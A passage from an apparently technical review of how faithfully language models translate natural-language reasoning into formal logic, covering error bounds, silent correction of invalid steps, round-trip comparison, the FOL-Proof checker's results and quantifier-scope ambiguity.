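lower bound = ½ × (share of valid steps refuted) + ½ × (share of altered steps proved) + (share of all steps with no usable translation)

This distinguishes translations that the prover proves, refutes or leaves undecided. An undecided translation does not count as an error, so a weak prover can make the bound too low but not too high.

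All four specialised translators silently corrected many steps. Goedel preserved valid steps best, but it also silently corrected the most on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected steps much less often.

The lower bound does not count translations that change a step's meaning but not its validity. A translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The test also covers only mathematics, where terms have precise definitions. A translator working with ordinary sentences has more opportunity to add an assumption that makes a step valid.

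### Measuring translation accuracy

In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) measured how often provable formulas match the everyday language they were translated from. On e-SNLI, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of their system's final translations, but only 63.3% were both accepted by Isabelle and judged accurate by a language model. The language model agreed with human annotators only 70% of the time. The annotators rated 52% of a small sample correct after revision, so the true rate may be lower than 63%.

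Revision can make a correct translation worse. In the annotated sample, it fixed 16% of the problems and broke 8%. These percentages would fit a sample of 25, with four fixed and two broken. Elsewhere in the test, translation again introduced a missing premise when the model tried to complete the proof by adding a premise the source did not state, that someone is human. The model meant to compare each formula with its source did not flag the addition.

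Another way to check a formula is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. Quan and colleagues did this with a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. Their system averaged 0.79 on e-SNLI and 0.60 on WorldTree, compared with 0.67 and 0.42 for Explanation-Refiner. These scores are hard to interpret because two sentences can be similar even if one contains a crucial error. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) points out that no procedure can decide whether one ordinary-language text supports another, so any comparison of this kind is only an estimate. Comparing sentences by meaning also relies on the kind of judgement that translation into logic was supposed to replace.

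Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a hand-built English grammar instead. Their program derives the possible readings of a sentence, turns them into formulas and has a solver test whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them. If the program cannot complete the analysis, it abstains. Clark and Katz compared it with other methods on 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas, half of them correct and half with a single error:

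| Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Best single language model as judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three language models | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Translating to English and back to logic | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The language models had about seven billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones would probably do better. The same models also translated sentences from the test sets themselves. Between 66% and 74% of their translations matched the reference on three standard sets of logic problems, but only 23% did on the long sentences. If each of the three sentences in a step independently has a 70% chance of being translated accurately, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.7³, or about 34%.

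FOL-Proof is accurate but leaves many questions unanswered. When Clark and Katz answered a question only if the program had accepted every formula, all the answers were correct, but they could answer only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter, 56.7% on PrOntoQA and 70.2% on RuleTaker. All three datasets contain artificial problems in simple English, and the program needs a set of interpretation rules for each new kind of material. It also does not recognise synonyms in general, which would be a serious limitation for science explanations that reword their facts.

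Even a perfect checker would have to deal with sentences that have more than one meaning. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that there is one book they all read:

∀*x* (Student(*x*) → ∃*y* (Book(*y*) ∧ Read(*x*, *y*)))

∃*y* (Book(*y*) ∧ ∀*x* (Student(*x*) → Read(*x*, *y*)))

Only the second reading supports the conclusion that two of the students have read the same book. FOL-Proof would accept either formula because each is a possible reading. It has also accepted unlikely readings, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P".

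Clark and Katz cite an audit that found up to 48% of sentences in translation datasets had more than one legitimate reading. A translator can therefore make a step provable by choosing a particular reading, without making a grammatical mistake. For example, a proof of the bean-plant explanation needs an "only" that the text leaves out, and a reader has to know whether the formula adds it.
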